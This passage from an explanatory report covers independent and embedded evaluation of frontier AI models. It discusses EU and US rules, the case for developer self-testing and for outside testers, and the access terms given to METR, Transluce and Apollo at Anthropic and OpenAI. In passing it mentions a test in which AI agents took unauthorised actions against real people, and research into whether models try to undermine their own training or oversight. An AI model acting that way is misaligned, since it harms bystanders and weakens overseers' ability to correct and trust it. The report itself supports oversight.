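The French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes have since each published a post on one of these questions, but the posts do not represent an agreed position of the whole network. The network's July document still treats prioritisation as an open question, and also leaves open whether it is good practice to use a version of a test that needs less computing power.

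The disagreement about risk models matters little for risk assessment, which needs a threat model either way. It matters more for other evaluations, such as comparing how well two models do mathematics.

Members agree that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. An assessor who is short of time should therefore drop a whole test before dropping the checks on the others.

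### What laws and voluntary codes require

Unlike the guidance from INESIA, the network and NIST, Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. The article doesn't specify who has to do the testing.

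The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists possible evaluation methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift trials and simulations. The International Network notes that the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the test was meant to examine and not a fault in the test, and reproducibility means that other people can get the same result.

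Companies that sign the code also agree to use independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits might not involve new tests of a model, since an auditor can instead check whether the company followed its procedures.

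Some developers have also made voluntary pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### The case for developers testing their own systems

Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. They can test unfinished versions during training, study a model's internal activity and search their own records, as Anthropic did with 481 million transcripts. They can often fix a fault without waiting for an outsider's report.

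Developers can also keep dangerous details inside the company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Outside testers make mistakes too. UK AISI ran the hacking test in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people. Outside testers may also unknowingly test a faulty copy of a model, because a company hosting it can change its settings or introduce bugs. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

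### The case for outsiders

The main objection to self-testing is that the developer benefits from a favourable result. It can get one without lying, by choosing a lenient grader, stopping once the scores look good, or leaving an unfavourable finding out of the report.

Even an honest developer has blind spots. Its testers may share the assumptions of the people who built the model, another of the shared causes of error discussed in the previous section. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says it uses third parties to protect against blind spots, check safety claims and make risks more transparent.

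An outsider can check a developer's results without repeating all of the work. Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 0.5%, and an outsider runs 200 new cases of the same kind and finds six failures. If the reported rate were right, the chance of finding six or more would be less than one in 1,000. The outsider's test wouldn't establish the exact failure rate, but it would give a buyer good reason not to rely on the developer's figure.

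It therefore makes sense for the developer to run the routine tests, while outsiders can check a sample and choose some tests of their own. The shop can apply the same idea without hiring anyone. The team that built the chatbot wants it released, so the shop could ask its finance department to run the refund tests, since that department would have to account for the losses.

### What limits an outside evaluator

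An evaluator can be independent on paper and still learn very little. The main limits are access, time, payment and control over publication.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from a company's internal use of a model, and others depend on its procedures and monitoring, which testers can't see by sending prompts to the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the argument doesn't depend on which evaluators do that work.

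Evaluators that depend on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise that developer, but refusing the fees means finding other funding or staying small. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so unlike a non-profit evaluator such as METR, it has a commercial interest in the technology.

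A developer that controls publication can undo the other safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version with fewer restrictions and could read the model's private reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's write-up before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers could at least take it into account.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

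In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work on their premises. Anthropic said in October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms.

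| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has screened and approved |
| Time | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's commitment | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
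| Publication | Anthropic can't block a report but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |
| Results on internal models | No general ban reported | Transluce can't publish them |

Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator in most of these respects. The difference in redactions is especially important, because "non-public information" could describe nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. The ban on publishing results about internal models also covers some of the systems for which inside access is most useful.

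Transluce has some protection. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can ask for more access, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and can say publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organisation, so its review can't replace one by a public authority.

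OpenAI's agreements also differ from one another. Under one, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, or that of their successors. The staff will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and can publicly explain the limits of their work.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give assessors employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce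 and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Whether inside access is enough

Even when an evaluator has good access, readers may not see much of its evidence, as a METR report in November 2026 showed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

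A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to provide the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. It accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and some critics do not. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably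 have to withdraw from an audit.

METR criticised Anthropic in its review of the company's risk report despite these ties, but nobody knows what an evaluator without them would have written. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

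A legal right of access would remove that weakness, but a second evaluator or a public authority would still need to see the unredacted report to solve the problem of secret evidence. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its pilot easier to compare with later ones.
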